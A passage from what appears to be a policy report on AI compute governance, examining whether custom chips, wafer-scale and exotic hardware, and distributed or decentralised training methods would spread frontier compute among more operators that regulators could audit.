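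In *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, Mary Tripsas (1997) tested a similar idea on the makers of typesetting machines between 1886 and 1990. The early machines cast type from hot metal. Later generations formed letters by photography, then digitally on a cathode-ray tube, then with a laser. Each change required engineering skills the established firms lacked, and their first attempts were generally worse than the newcomers' machines. Yet firms like Mergenthaler Linotype survived for decades, largely because they owned the typefaces printers wanted. Newcomers did best when a new technology also made the established firms' factories and sales networks less valuable.

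By this reasoning, an assessor should ask whether new hardware would make the operators' other assets less valuable. A chip that made large data centers unnecessary would do so, but a faster chip that works in their existing data centers would not.

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson looked at skills instead of assets. They studied American cement makers, airlines and minicomputer manufacturers, and divided the big technical changes in each industry into those that built on existing firms' skills and those that made those skills obsolete. New firms usually introduced the changes that made skills obsolete, and many other firms then entered the industry. Existing firms usually introduced the changes that built on their skills, and conditions in the industry became more settled.

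Airlines most resemble AI operators, since they buy complicated machines from other companies and run them for customers. Tushman and Anderson classed the jet as a change that built on airlines' skills. It disrupted aircraft makers much more. Boeing, which had been a minor maker of airliners, overtook Douglas, while American, United and Pan Am all survived the switch to jets. The comparison is imperfect because federal regulators kept almost all new competitors out of the main American routes until 1978, and nobody regulates entry into cloud computing that way.

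#### Who has a reason to invest in a replacement

Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to invest in a replacement for an existing product. If a company earns $100 million a year from an old product and could replace it with one that earns $120 million, it would gain only $20 million a year by switching, whereas a newcomer with the same invention would gain the whole $120 million.

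Richard Gilbert and David Newbery came to the opposite conclusion in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), because they asked what the monopolist would lose if someone else got the invention. Suppose the monopolist could earn $110 million a year by controlling both products, but only $40 million if it had to compete with a newcomer that also earned $40 million. The monopolist would then pay up to $70 million a year for the invention, and the newcomer up to $40 million. The monopolist wins the bidding whenever its profit alone would exceed the two competitors' combined profits. Jennifer Reinganum showed a year later that Arrow's conclusion can still hold if success is uncertain and the invention would drive the old product out of the market.

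Nvidia is in the monopolist's position in AI hardware. Operators pay its profits, which Bernstein put at about 29% of the cost of building a gigawatt of AI data centre. A large operator therefore has a newcomer's motive to replace the GPU, along with the sites, customers and cash that a newcomer lacks. A much better chip would lower the rent the operator could charge for its old ones, but that would happen whoever bought the new chips, so refusing to buy them wouldn't help unless the operator could keep them off the market altogether.

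Together, the theories predict that new hardware would cause trouble for chip vendors but that the same operators would remain in place. But these scholars studied industries very different from AI, and none set out to explain who owns data centres.

### Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves

Google has gone furthest in replacing the GPU. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that around three-quarters of Google's AI compute comes from TPUs. Google owns about 25% of the world's AI compute, so its TPUs alone make up about 19% of the world total, probably more than any other company owns in chips of all kinds. Google began using TPUs in 2015 and has since largely stopped depending on Nvidia, without any change in who owns or runs its data centres.

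Amazon bought a chip designer, Annapurna Labs, in 2015 and now designs the Trainium accelerators that fill its Project Rainier site in Indiana. Amazon owns the chips and runs the building, and Anthropic rents much of its compute there. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic signed a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, with a target of 1 gigawatt of Trainium online that year.

These cases support the theories, but there are only two of them. Epoch AI finds that the hyperscalers other than Google, including Amazon, rely mainly on Nvidia. So more than ten years after the first TPU, only one of the five had switched most of its compute to its own design. TPUs and Trainium are also ordinary digital chips from advanced foundries, so they are weak evidence of what a new substrate would do. And a company usually starts designing accelerators because it is already large, so it is unsurprising that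 Google's chips ended up in Google's data centres.

In-house chips can also create new owners, as Anthropic's order for TPUs shows. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI is reportedly also interested in investing in its own compute. If both go ahead, two developers that used to rent nearly all their compute would become large owners.

### Cerebras and Groq

Cerebras Systems, a Californian company, makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. Cerebras (2026) says in its prospectus that the chip is 58 times the size of Nvidia's B200. The memory is on the same piece of silicon as the processors, so data travels only a short distance and the chip can generate text very quickly. The company claims its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems when running open models. Anyone with enough money can buy or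 rent these machines, so they are a better test than the TPU of who ends up with a new kind of chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO* reports that two clients had provided 86% of the chipmaker's revenue, one of them an AI university in Abu Dhabi. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, was both an investor in Cerebras and one of its largest customers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI signs $12.9 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras* (2026). Cerebras's first big buyers weren't hyperscalers, which is some evidence against the expectation that hyperscalers would be the first to buy an unfamiliar chip. But it doesn't suggest that small companies would be first either.

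Cerebras then signed a much larger contract with OpenAI in December 2025. According to a quarterly report from Cerebras (2026), OpenAI must buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, with a term of three or four years for each part that it can extend to at most five. It may also buy another 1.25 gigawatts by the end of 2030. OpenAI lent Cerebras about $1 billion to build the infrastructure, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI received warrants to buy up to 33.4 million Cerebras shares. Press reports in January valued the contract at more than $10 billion, but the prospectus says more than $20 billion.

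Three hyperscalers followed during 2026.

| Customer | Who will run the machines | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cerebras, in buildings it owns or leases | 750 megawatts, worth more than $20 billion |
| Amazon | Amazon, in its own data centres | Binding term sheet; service due in early 2027 |
| Oracle | Oracle, in its own data centres | Service due in summer 2027 |
| Microsoft | Apparently Cerebras, since it is a cloud deal | Details due in 2027 |

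The date for Amazon's service comes from StorageNewsletter (2026), and the information on Oracle and Microsoft comes from CNA's *Cerebras shares jump 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026). The hyperscalers' deals may be small. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Cerebras's backlog of orders rose only from $25 billion in August to $26 billion at the end of September, and that much of that backlog is from OpenAI.

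Even the OpenAI contract is modest by the standards of frontier compute. If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2027, as its own forecast might imply, the contract's 750 megawatts would be about 6% of it. Cerebras expects revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026, while OpenAI's president has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute that year. Most of Cerebras's contracted revenue is also years away. In the spring of 2026, it expected to earn only $4 billion of its $25 billion backlog, or 16%, by the end of March 2028.

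#### A chip vendor that becomes an operator

Under the OpenAI contract, Cerebras keeps its machines and sells OpenAI a cloud service, much as some makers of Bitcoin-mining chips kept their machines and mined with them. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports that revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled from a year earlier to $141.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million.

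Cerebras has contracted for 700 megawatts of data-centre power to be delivered by the end of 2027, including at sites in Norway and Finland. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, was running 850 megawatts at the end of 2025. If Cerebras gets all that power on time, the maker of a new kind of chip will have become an operator nearly as large as CoreWeave was then. That would be consistent with Teece's theory, but not with the expectation that hyperscalers will absorb every new chip.

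Power and buildings have nevertheless been the main obstacle. *Cerebras Quartalszahlen*, on the German investor site aktiencheck, reports that Cerebras is behind schedule on the OpenAI contract because it lacks data centres. CNA reports that Cerebras lacked the capacity for a broad launch of Ultrafast, a faster service that OpenAI previewed in August 2026. When OpenAI later released an Ultrafast mode for a newer model, it used Nvidia GPUs, as 杨 reports in *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, and Cerebras's shares fell 20% in a week. OpenAI may also have had technical reasons for using Nvidia. Still, Cerebras had a very fast chip, a $20 billion contract and a billion-dollar loan but couldn't get enough data centres, which fits Teece's argument well.

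The wafer-scale chip also hasn't displaced the GPU, even at Cerebras. AMD (2026) announced in July that it and Cerebras would combine their hardware in one inference system. AMD's GPUs process the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and Cerebras's chips generate the answer, which depends more on fast memory. Cerebras plans to install AMD's machines in its own data centres. An operator that wants the new chip's benefits may therefore have to buy two kinds of hardware and make them work together, which would suit large operators better than small ones.

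#### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Groq, another American start-up, designed an inference chip that also keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and about 90% of Groq's employees were to move to Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*.

This looks like the behaviour Gilbert and Newbery describe, in which the leading firm pays more for a rival technology than anyone else would. That motive is inferred, though, and Nvidia may simply have wanted a better inference chip. Either way, operators that want the technology may end up buying it from the company that already sells them GPUs, and an assessor who expected Groq's chip to add a vendor would have to lower the count.

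Groq's design also shows why a faster chip doesn't always mean a smaller installation. Its first chip has about 230 megabytes of memory, so storing a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about 300 of these chips. A single H100, with 80 gigabytes, could hold the same model.

### Optical, brain-inspired, analogue and quantum hardware

Wafer-scale chips and TPUs are still digital silicon. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues dismissed more exotic hardware as speculative, distant or useful mainly for inference.

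The table gives a public milestone for each of the four kinds of hardware. No one appears to have trained a frontier-size model on any of them by late 2026.

| Hardware | Can it train large models? | Does it need a large site? | Does it need advanced chip factories? | Main funders | Public milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | Not shown | Probably, for frontier work | Less for the optical parts, more for the control chips | Venture investors, Microsoft | Ran existing image and language models (2025) |
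| Brain-inspired | Not shown at scale | Not to serve one copy of a model | Sometimes | Intel, IBM, public laboratories | Research system of 1,152 chips (2024) |
| Analogue | Difficult, because of noise | Not for small models | Silicon factories, often with older processes | IBM, start-ups | Speech recognition on five chips (2023) |
| Quantum | Poorly suited | A specialised site | Specialised production lines | Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, governments | Fewer errors as a protected unit of data grew (2024) |

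#### Optical

An optical processor represents numbers by the brightness or phase of light. The light passes through components that the operator has set to match a model's weights, which multiplies the numbers by those weights. A detector then adds up the results. The multiplication takes very little energy, but converting electrical signals into light and back takes a good deal more. The machine also needs ordinary memory to hold the model.

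*Universal Photonic Artificial Intelligence Acceleration* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a working photonic processor from the start-up Lightmatter. It ran standard image and language models almost as accurately as a digital chip, at 65.5 trillion operations per second, using about 80 watts. An H100 peaks at 990 trillion operations per second and uses up to about 700 watts. On those figures, the H100 does about 15 times as many operations per second and about 1.7 times as many per watt. The comparison is rough because the two chips use different number formats, but it gives an operator no reason to switch yet.

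Optical technology has made faster progress in the links between chips. Lightmatter sells such links, and Nvidia has built optics into its network switches. Better links make it easier to join tens of thousands of accelerators, which helps the operators that have that many.

#### Brain-inspired

Sandia National Laboratories received Intel's Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 chips that compute with spikes, in 2024. It is about the size of a microwave oven and uses at most 2,600 watts. Researchers use it for scientific and optimisation problems, not for training large language models.

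IBM's NorthPole, the chip tested on a 3-billion-weight language model, is closer to commercial AI. It is a digital chip that borrows the brain's layout but doesn't use spikes. Kashif and colleagues describe the test system as one server with 16 cards, each holding 192 megabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, the model took up about half of the server's 3 gigabytes or so. A model with a trillion weights, the size of some open models, would need at least 163 of these servers at that precision. They would fill about eight racks, far too much for a home but well within the means of a university or a medium-sized company.

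The 2024 judgement looks weaker for inference but holds for training, which requires storing far more than the weights and using more precise numbers than NorthPole offers. Chinese researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPUs from the Chinese vendor MetaX to train SpikingBrain, a family of language models that pass signals partly as spikes and have up to 76 billion weights.

#### Analogue

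Analogue chips store each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, usually how easily it conducts electricity. If the chip applies voltages V₁, V₂ and so on to cells with conductances G₁, G₂ and so on, the current in the wire that joins them is

I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …

The chip computes the sum of products that a neural network needs in one step, without moving the weights. But the cells are noisy, and their values drift over time. Noise matters less in inference, where small errors often cancel out. It matters more in training, which makes a huge number of tiny adjustments to the weights that noise can easily swamp.

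In one of the larger demonstrations, IBM researchers spread a speech model with about 45 million weights over five chips, or about 9 million weights per chip (Ambrogio and colleagues, *An Analog-AI Chip for Energy-Efficient Speech Recognition and Transcription*, 2023). At that density, a trillion-weight model would need more than 110,000 chips. Later designs can fit more weights on each chip, but density would have to increase enormously before a small owner could run a frontier model. Developers will also have to train these models on digital machines first, until someone solves the problem of noise in analog chips.

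#### Quantum

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and some algorithms use this to solve particular problems in far fewer steps. Training a neural network on trillions of words isn't known to be one of those problems. It involves doing fairly simple arithmetic on a great deal of data, and quantum computers read data very slowly.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) assumed a generous future quantum computer with 10,000 error-corrected qubits and found that it could read data at only about 1 gigabit per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed of a single GPU. At that rate, reading a trillion 8-bit weights once would take over two hours. A training run that read them 100,000 times would take 25 years for the reading alone. A better algorithm might read the weights less often, but nobody has a convincing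 one.

Quantum computers would also be the least likely of the four to spread ownership. Several designs must run at temperatures close to absolute zero, and most users already reach quantum computers through cloud services from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM all build their own quantum chips, so three of the five hyperscalers are funding the technology and could own it.

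The 2024 judgement therefore still looks fairly accurate, though optical computing is somewhat further along than Sastry and colleagues expected and inference is more open to change. A few of the large operators are also funding much of the research. An assessor who hears of a breakthrough should check whether the new machine has trained a large model from scratch or only run one already trained on GPUs. Only training from scratch would threaten large sites' hold on frontier training, while running a trained model matters for small devices that need no data centre.

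### How CoreWeave and xAI became large operators

CoreWeave and xAI are the best evidence that newcomers can still become large owners of AI compute, and neither used a new kind of chip. CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum on GPUs, and by the end of 2025 it was probably the sixth-largest owner of AI compute. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and the company says it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 and 2 held about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 alone to about 1.4 million.

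CoreWeave and xAI both had the complementary assets or found someone to supply them. CoreWeave already ran GPUs in bulk, had Nvidia as a shareholder, and signed up Microsoft as its largest customer. Musk could raise billions of dollars for xAI before it had much revenue. Epoch AI notes that some of xAI's data centres may have joint owners, such as outside investors. A regulator seeking to hold someone responsible for such a site should go to the company that runs it, not to its shareholders.

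CoreWeave and xAI haven't replaced any of the hyperscalers. Together they owned about 7% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI finds that the five hyperscalers' combined share rose during the two years when both companies were growing fastest. The share that CoreWeave and xAI gained came from other smaller owners. A regulator would now have about seven very large owners to deal with, up from five.

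Even if more companies entered at the scale of CoreWeave and xAI, there would still be few large operators. Those two hold an average of about 3.5% of the world's compute each, and everyone other than the hyperscalers holds 29% in total. That is enough for only eight companies of this size, including CoreWeave and xAI. For there to be 50 large operators, the hyperscalers would have to lose most of their share or the newcomers would have to be much smaller.

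Entrants can also lose their independence. SpaceX has bought xAI, which entered as a developer with its own machines, and now rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a competitor. CoreWeave relies heavily on a single customer, Microsoft. If demand fell, either company might sell its sites to a larger operator.

A new chip could add a few large owners of compute. Cerebras is on its way to becoming an operator, Anthropic is buying TPUs, and OpenAI has been developing its own chip with Broadcom. If all three became large owners and all the current ones remained, there would be about ten. The regulator who could do ten full audits a year could still audit each owner once, but would have no capacity for second audits.

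## Hardware and training methods that could spread frontier compute

New chips have so far added large owners one or two at a time. The number of owners would grow from ten to several hundred only if a technical change cut the hardware a frontier developer needs or let many small owners combine theirs. Ansari lists more efficient algorithms and distributed training among the main threats to compute governance. Very efficient small devices might be another, but only some of these changes would add operators.

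### Cheaper computing

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens as a dollar buys a better AI model each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Part of the saving came from cheaper hardware and part from algorithms that need fewer operations. One formula combines them:

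p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts an investment of i dollars into operations, and f_a converts those operations into a model with performance p.

When either function improves, more organisations can afford to train a model of a given quality, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each organisation can also train a better model on the same budget, which they call the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually reach new capabilities first, even while older capabilities spread.

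Suppose a new chip does ten times as much computing per dollar. The table starts from the H100 rental price used earlier, and its figures are rounded.

| Budget | Operations with present chips | Operations with the new chip |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| $50 billion | 10^28 | 10^29 |

The smaller budget used to pay for about half of a GPT-4-sized training run, and now it pays for almost five. But the richer developer can still buy 1,000 times as much computing as the poorer one. If each tenfold increase in operations adds the same amount to a model's performance, both developers gain that amount and the gap between them stays at three times that amount.

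More organisations could then afford today's largest training run, but the leaders can move on to larger ones. The number of firms at the frontier therefore depends on whether the leaders keep spending.

Leading developers have raised their spending. Pilz and colleagues write that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020 and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million by 2023. Leading developers also keep many of their algorithms secret, and some design their own chips, so they may benefit from efficiency gains first. They can't increase their budgets exponentially forever, but when they stop, the ratio between large and small budgets would stop growing rather than shrink.

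Cheaper computing also increases the number of developers more readily than the number of operators, because a company that can now afford a $5 billion training run may well rent the chips from Microsoft or Google.

#### How long a lead lasts

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing GPUs deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and that the operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. If both trends continued, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget could match the leader's current model in about five and a half years. With hardware improvements alone, it would take 20 years. Language models may improve at a different rate, so these figures are only a guide.

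On the same trends, costs fall tenfold in a little under two years. A chip that was suddenly ten times better would therefore give everyone about two years of ordinary progress at once, and would affect access in the same way that progress already does.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who can run the model can use it immediately, so access to a capability can spread much faster than frontier compute does.

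#### When the absolute level matters more than the ratio

In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model may win most of the rewards, so the ratio between budgets matters a lot. The absolute amount of compute matters more when a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. Suppose a dangerous ability appears in models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The developer with $50 million couldn't train such a model with present chips but could with the new one. The richer developer would still have its thousandfold lead, but that lead would help other people only if its better models could defend them.

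Pilz and colleagues think this might work for cybersecurity, where the leader's models could find flaws in software before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a very good model may not find a cure for something a weaker model helped design. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3.

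Cheaper computing would increase the number of frontier developers most if larger models stopped being more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from training a bigger one. Once the leaders reach a ceiling like that, each fall in the cost of computing lets more organisations catch up. The leaders may still keep their customers, for example by building the model into software that people already use. But developers are still planning much larger training runs, which suggests they don't expect general-purpose models to reach a ceiling soon.

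So cheaper computing is a strong reason to expect any particular capability to spread, and a weak reason to expect hundreds of frontier operators.

### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually train a large model by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the data. After each batch, every group calculates changes to the weights, and all the groups average their changes before starting the next batch, so one slow group delays the rest. The chips have to exchange updates several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

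Keeping a large training run going is hard even inside a data centre. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta could replace a failed chip and restart from a saved copy because it controlled the whole cluster.

Over a home internet connection, the exchange itself becomes the problem. The time it takes is roughly

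t = 2 × N × b / w

where N is the number of weights, b is the number of bits used for each one, and w is the speed of the connection in bits per second. The 2 is there because each machine has to send its changes and receive the average. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, and 32 bits per weight, one exchange takes about eight days. Training needed about 235,000 of them, so the exchanges alone would take some 5,000 years.

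#### How to send less

Low-communication methods reduce this traffic in several ways that developers can combine. With DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each group trains alone for many steps before exchanging anything. Its inventors found that groups could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. Other methods shrink the messages or send them in the background while the chips keep computing.

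*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far the messages can shrink. The software divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, or about 146 times less. Each machine stores what it left out and adds it to later messages. The groups also exchange changes only once every 30 steps, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 4,400. In a typical round, the chips computed for 20 minutes, then communicated for 70 seconds.

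Dividing 5,000 years by 4,400 gives a little over one year, which suggests how much difference this makes. That figure is optimistic because Covenant's contributors each download everyone else's changes, so traffic increases as the network grows. Also, nobody has shown that the method works equally well on a model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

Sending less data between groups also wastes some compute. Epoch AI reports that going from one group to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect on the model as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as one data centre to produce an equally good model. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, but any penalty that grows with the number of groups favours a few large contributors over many small ones.

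### One company with many sites

The same methods have very different effects depending on who owns the machines. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls training "distributed" when one organisation directs it across distant sites, and "decentralised" when it runs on computers that a community contributes. OpenAI's training of GPT-4.5 across several data centres was distributed. Distributed training removes the developer's need for one enormous site, but a regulator can still hold a single developer responsible.

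Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a large hypothetical example of what this report calls distributed training, although the title uses the word "decentralized". In the example, a company needs 10 gigawatts for a single training run and can't find that much power in one place. So it builds data centres beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of fibre.

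The network would train a model with 72 trillion weights. Each batch of data would take about 4.8 seconds to process and each exchange about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, the exchanges would add less than five days to a 100-day run. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of either the estimated $90 billion for the buildings or the $150 billion for servers. These sites don't need low-communication methods, because a company that spends this much can afford its own fibre.

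The calculation is based on hardware specifications, and no company has trained a model across distant data centres at 10 gigawatts. But Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, so the basic method works.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get them, because a network of sites has more parts that can fail and needs permits in several states. It expects companies to spread clusters above 10 gigawatts over several sites.

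Distributed training would probably make frontier compute more concentrated. It relaxes the limit on power at a single site, which has been one of the few limits that affect the largest operators more than their smaller rivals. It also helps a neocloud with several sites, but at the $38 billion per gigawatt given earlier, even the smallest of the 23 sites would cost about $11 billion. Even if a different company owned each site and they all agreed to work together, there would be only 23 operators to supervise.

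### Many owners and one model

Decentralised training could spread frontier compute among far more owners. Its supporters want to pool enough privately owned computers to make open models that rival the leading companies' products. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes a fully decentralised design in which no central authority approves new machines, the machines check one another's work, and training continues if any of them leaves. Such a network might have no organisation that a regulator could hold responsible. No project had achieved full decentralisation when the paper appeared in 2025.

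The table compares four decentralised training runs with xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations and was the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2025. The operations for the decentralised runs are estimated using a standard approximation, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

| Run | Contributors | Weights | Training operations | Grok 4's run was larger by |
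|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 groups of chips | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 times |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Approved participants only | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 times |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 17 at a time on average | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 1,000 times |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 330 machines | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 19,000 times |

The real gap in 2026 is probably wider, since the leading developers have gone on to newer models.

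Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 24.2% for an early version of Consilience, which is about the score expected from guessing. Covenant-72B's result is good for a decentralised model, but Llama 2 came out in 2023 and wasn't the best model even then.

Covenant-72B also shows that decentralised training can rely on a small group of contributors with data-centre chips rather than thousands of people at home. The organisers expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, and the software accepted work from at most 20 contributors in each round. With eight chips each, 20 contributors would have 160 chips, compared with about 230,000 in Colossus 1. At least 70 different participants took part over the whole run and earned rewards through a blockchain.

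Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Machines joined the network 669 times and left 607 times during training. The model was divided into seven parts so that no contributor had to hold all of it. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s, and the model performed nearly as well as one trained in the usual way.

The run used very little compute, however. About 25 H100s could perform the operations in the table in 40 days at the 30% utilisation assumed earlier. At the run's rate per machine, matching GPT-4's training run in 40 days would take roughly 250,000 machines, and matching Grok 4's would take more than 6 million. These estimates ignore any further loss of efficiency as the network grows.

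Both 2026 runs also relied on particular organisations. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis controlled the single service that admitted machines and assigned each one a part of the model to work on. Covenant's contributors exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's storage. These organisations would have been the obvious first contacts for a regulator with questions about the runs.

#### Could these networks catch up?

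Epoch AI calculates that the largest decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030.

The newest runs give some reason to doubt the faster rate. Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, used about eight times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, reported in December 2024. That is a little over fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. Two runs can't establish a trend, but if the gap had been shrinking fourfold every year, the change should have been easy to see by then.

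Bandwidth may not be the limiting factor for these networks. Epoch AI and Avraham and colleagues both note that when developers split a model by layers, as Pluralis did, larger models are better suited to slow connections. Doubling the width of a layer doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the work each machine does between messages. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training at frontier scale is probably technically feasible, and that the main difficulty would be getting enough computers.

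It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many might join. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Running at its peak speed for 100 days, it could have done 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train GPT-4 but only a twenty-fifth of what Grok 4 took. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre and a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

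Bitcoin, which pays its contributors, is a more hopeful precedent for how large a training network could grow, but about 50 miners ended up with close to half of its capacity. A training network that paid enough to attract $30 billion of hardware would probably draw much of it from whoever had the cheapest power and chips, which could include existing neoclouds and Bitcoin miners.

Idle data-centre chips are another possible source. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide in late 2025, of which the largest site held less than 2%, so even a small idle fraction would provide a lot of compute. But most of those chips belong to the hyperscalers, which have little reason to lend them to a rival.

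#### Reinforcement learning

Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to spread across separate machines. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Producing attempts only requires running the model, so separate machines can do it with little communication. The machines can even use a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date.

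Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, with more than 800 machines producing attempts. These machines used four times as much compute as the ones that adjusted the weights. If developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a larger part of frontier training could be done on machines with scattered owners.

The INTELLECT models give some reason not to expect too much from decentralised training. INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model with 32 billion weights. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that it seemed to do worse than that model in later tests, though reinforcement learning in general may be the cause. Prime Intellect went back to a centralised cluster for its larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

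If decentralised training worked at frontier scale, it would add more operators than any other change in hardware or training methods. Current evidence suggests it's more likely to produce open models some way behind the frontier. Rules that apply only to large data centres won't cover those models, so their quality matters even if they never reach the frontier.

### Small efficient devices

If a device in a car or a hospital could do what now takes a data centre, frontier compute could have millions of owners. Kashif and colleagues argue that brain-inspired chips are moving in this direction and that rules based on counting operations would miss them. Besides NorthPole, they cite Intel's Loihi 2, which uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit. A GPU of similar accuracy uses 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much.

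Performance on recognizing handwritten digits, however, reached its ceiling about twenty years ago. A network that reads digits is tiny compared with a frontier language model, so an energy saving on one is weak evidence of a saving on the other. In the NorthPole test described earlier, the chips ran a small language model but didn't train it.

Kashif and colleagues also argue that brain-inspired chips blur the line between training a model and using it, because many can keep adjusting their own weights after someone buys them. If a device could learn a great deal this way, its owner would in effect be training a model. The uses they describe are much more limited, such as a health monitor that adapts to new signals. This could create problems for safety inspectors who need to know what a medical device has learned, but it wouldn't increase the number of operators with frontier compute.

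For frontier models, small devices matter mainly because running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one, because training also requires working out how to change each weight. Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took as many operations as writing roughly 3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. A machine that takes a few seconds to produce one of those answers would need centuries to repeat the training.

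Running a model for all its users can take more computing than training it did. If efficient devices took over that work, cloud companies would see less of how people use AI, but the number of places able to train a frontier model would stay about the same. The hyperscalers might use the freed chips to train larger models.

### Is AI compute just ordinary computing?

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, makes a broader objection in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025). He argues that what people call AI is a set of applications that grew out of decades of progress in computers, networks, data and software. On this view, AI has no hardware of its own to regulate, and a government that tried to control AI as a whole would have to control computing as a whole. (By "distributed computing" he means this whole connected system, which is much broader than training one model at several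 sites.)

No clear line separates AI calculations from others. The same GPU can train a chatbot, simulate the weather or render a video game. If compute governance depended on recognising AI wherever it happened, it would have to cover laptops and phones.

The levers in this report don't need that line, because they depend on scale. A company with 100,000 linked accelerators is unusual whatever it calls its work, and at most 160 sites of that size existed at the end of 2025. For the same reason, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing out of compute governance. They accept that this leaves other policies to handle some risks, including those from specialised military systems that need little compute.

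This reply holds as long as frontier training needs machines that few organisations own. Mueller's objection is already fairly strong for small specialised models like AlphaFold and for running finished models, which almost any suitable hardware can do. It would become strong for frontier training too if decentralised networks closed the thousandfold gap, because a regulator would then find parts of a frontier cluster among ordinary computers.

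## Competition policy and national programmes that add operators

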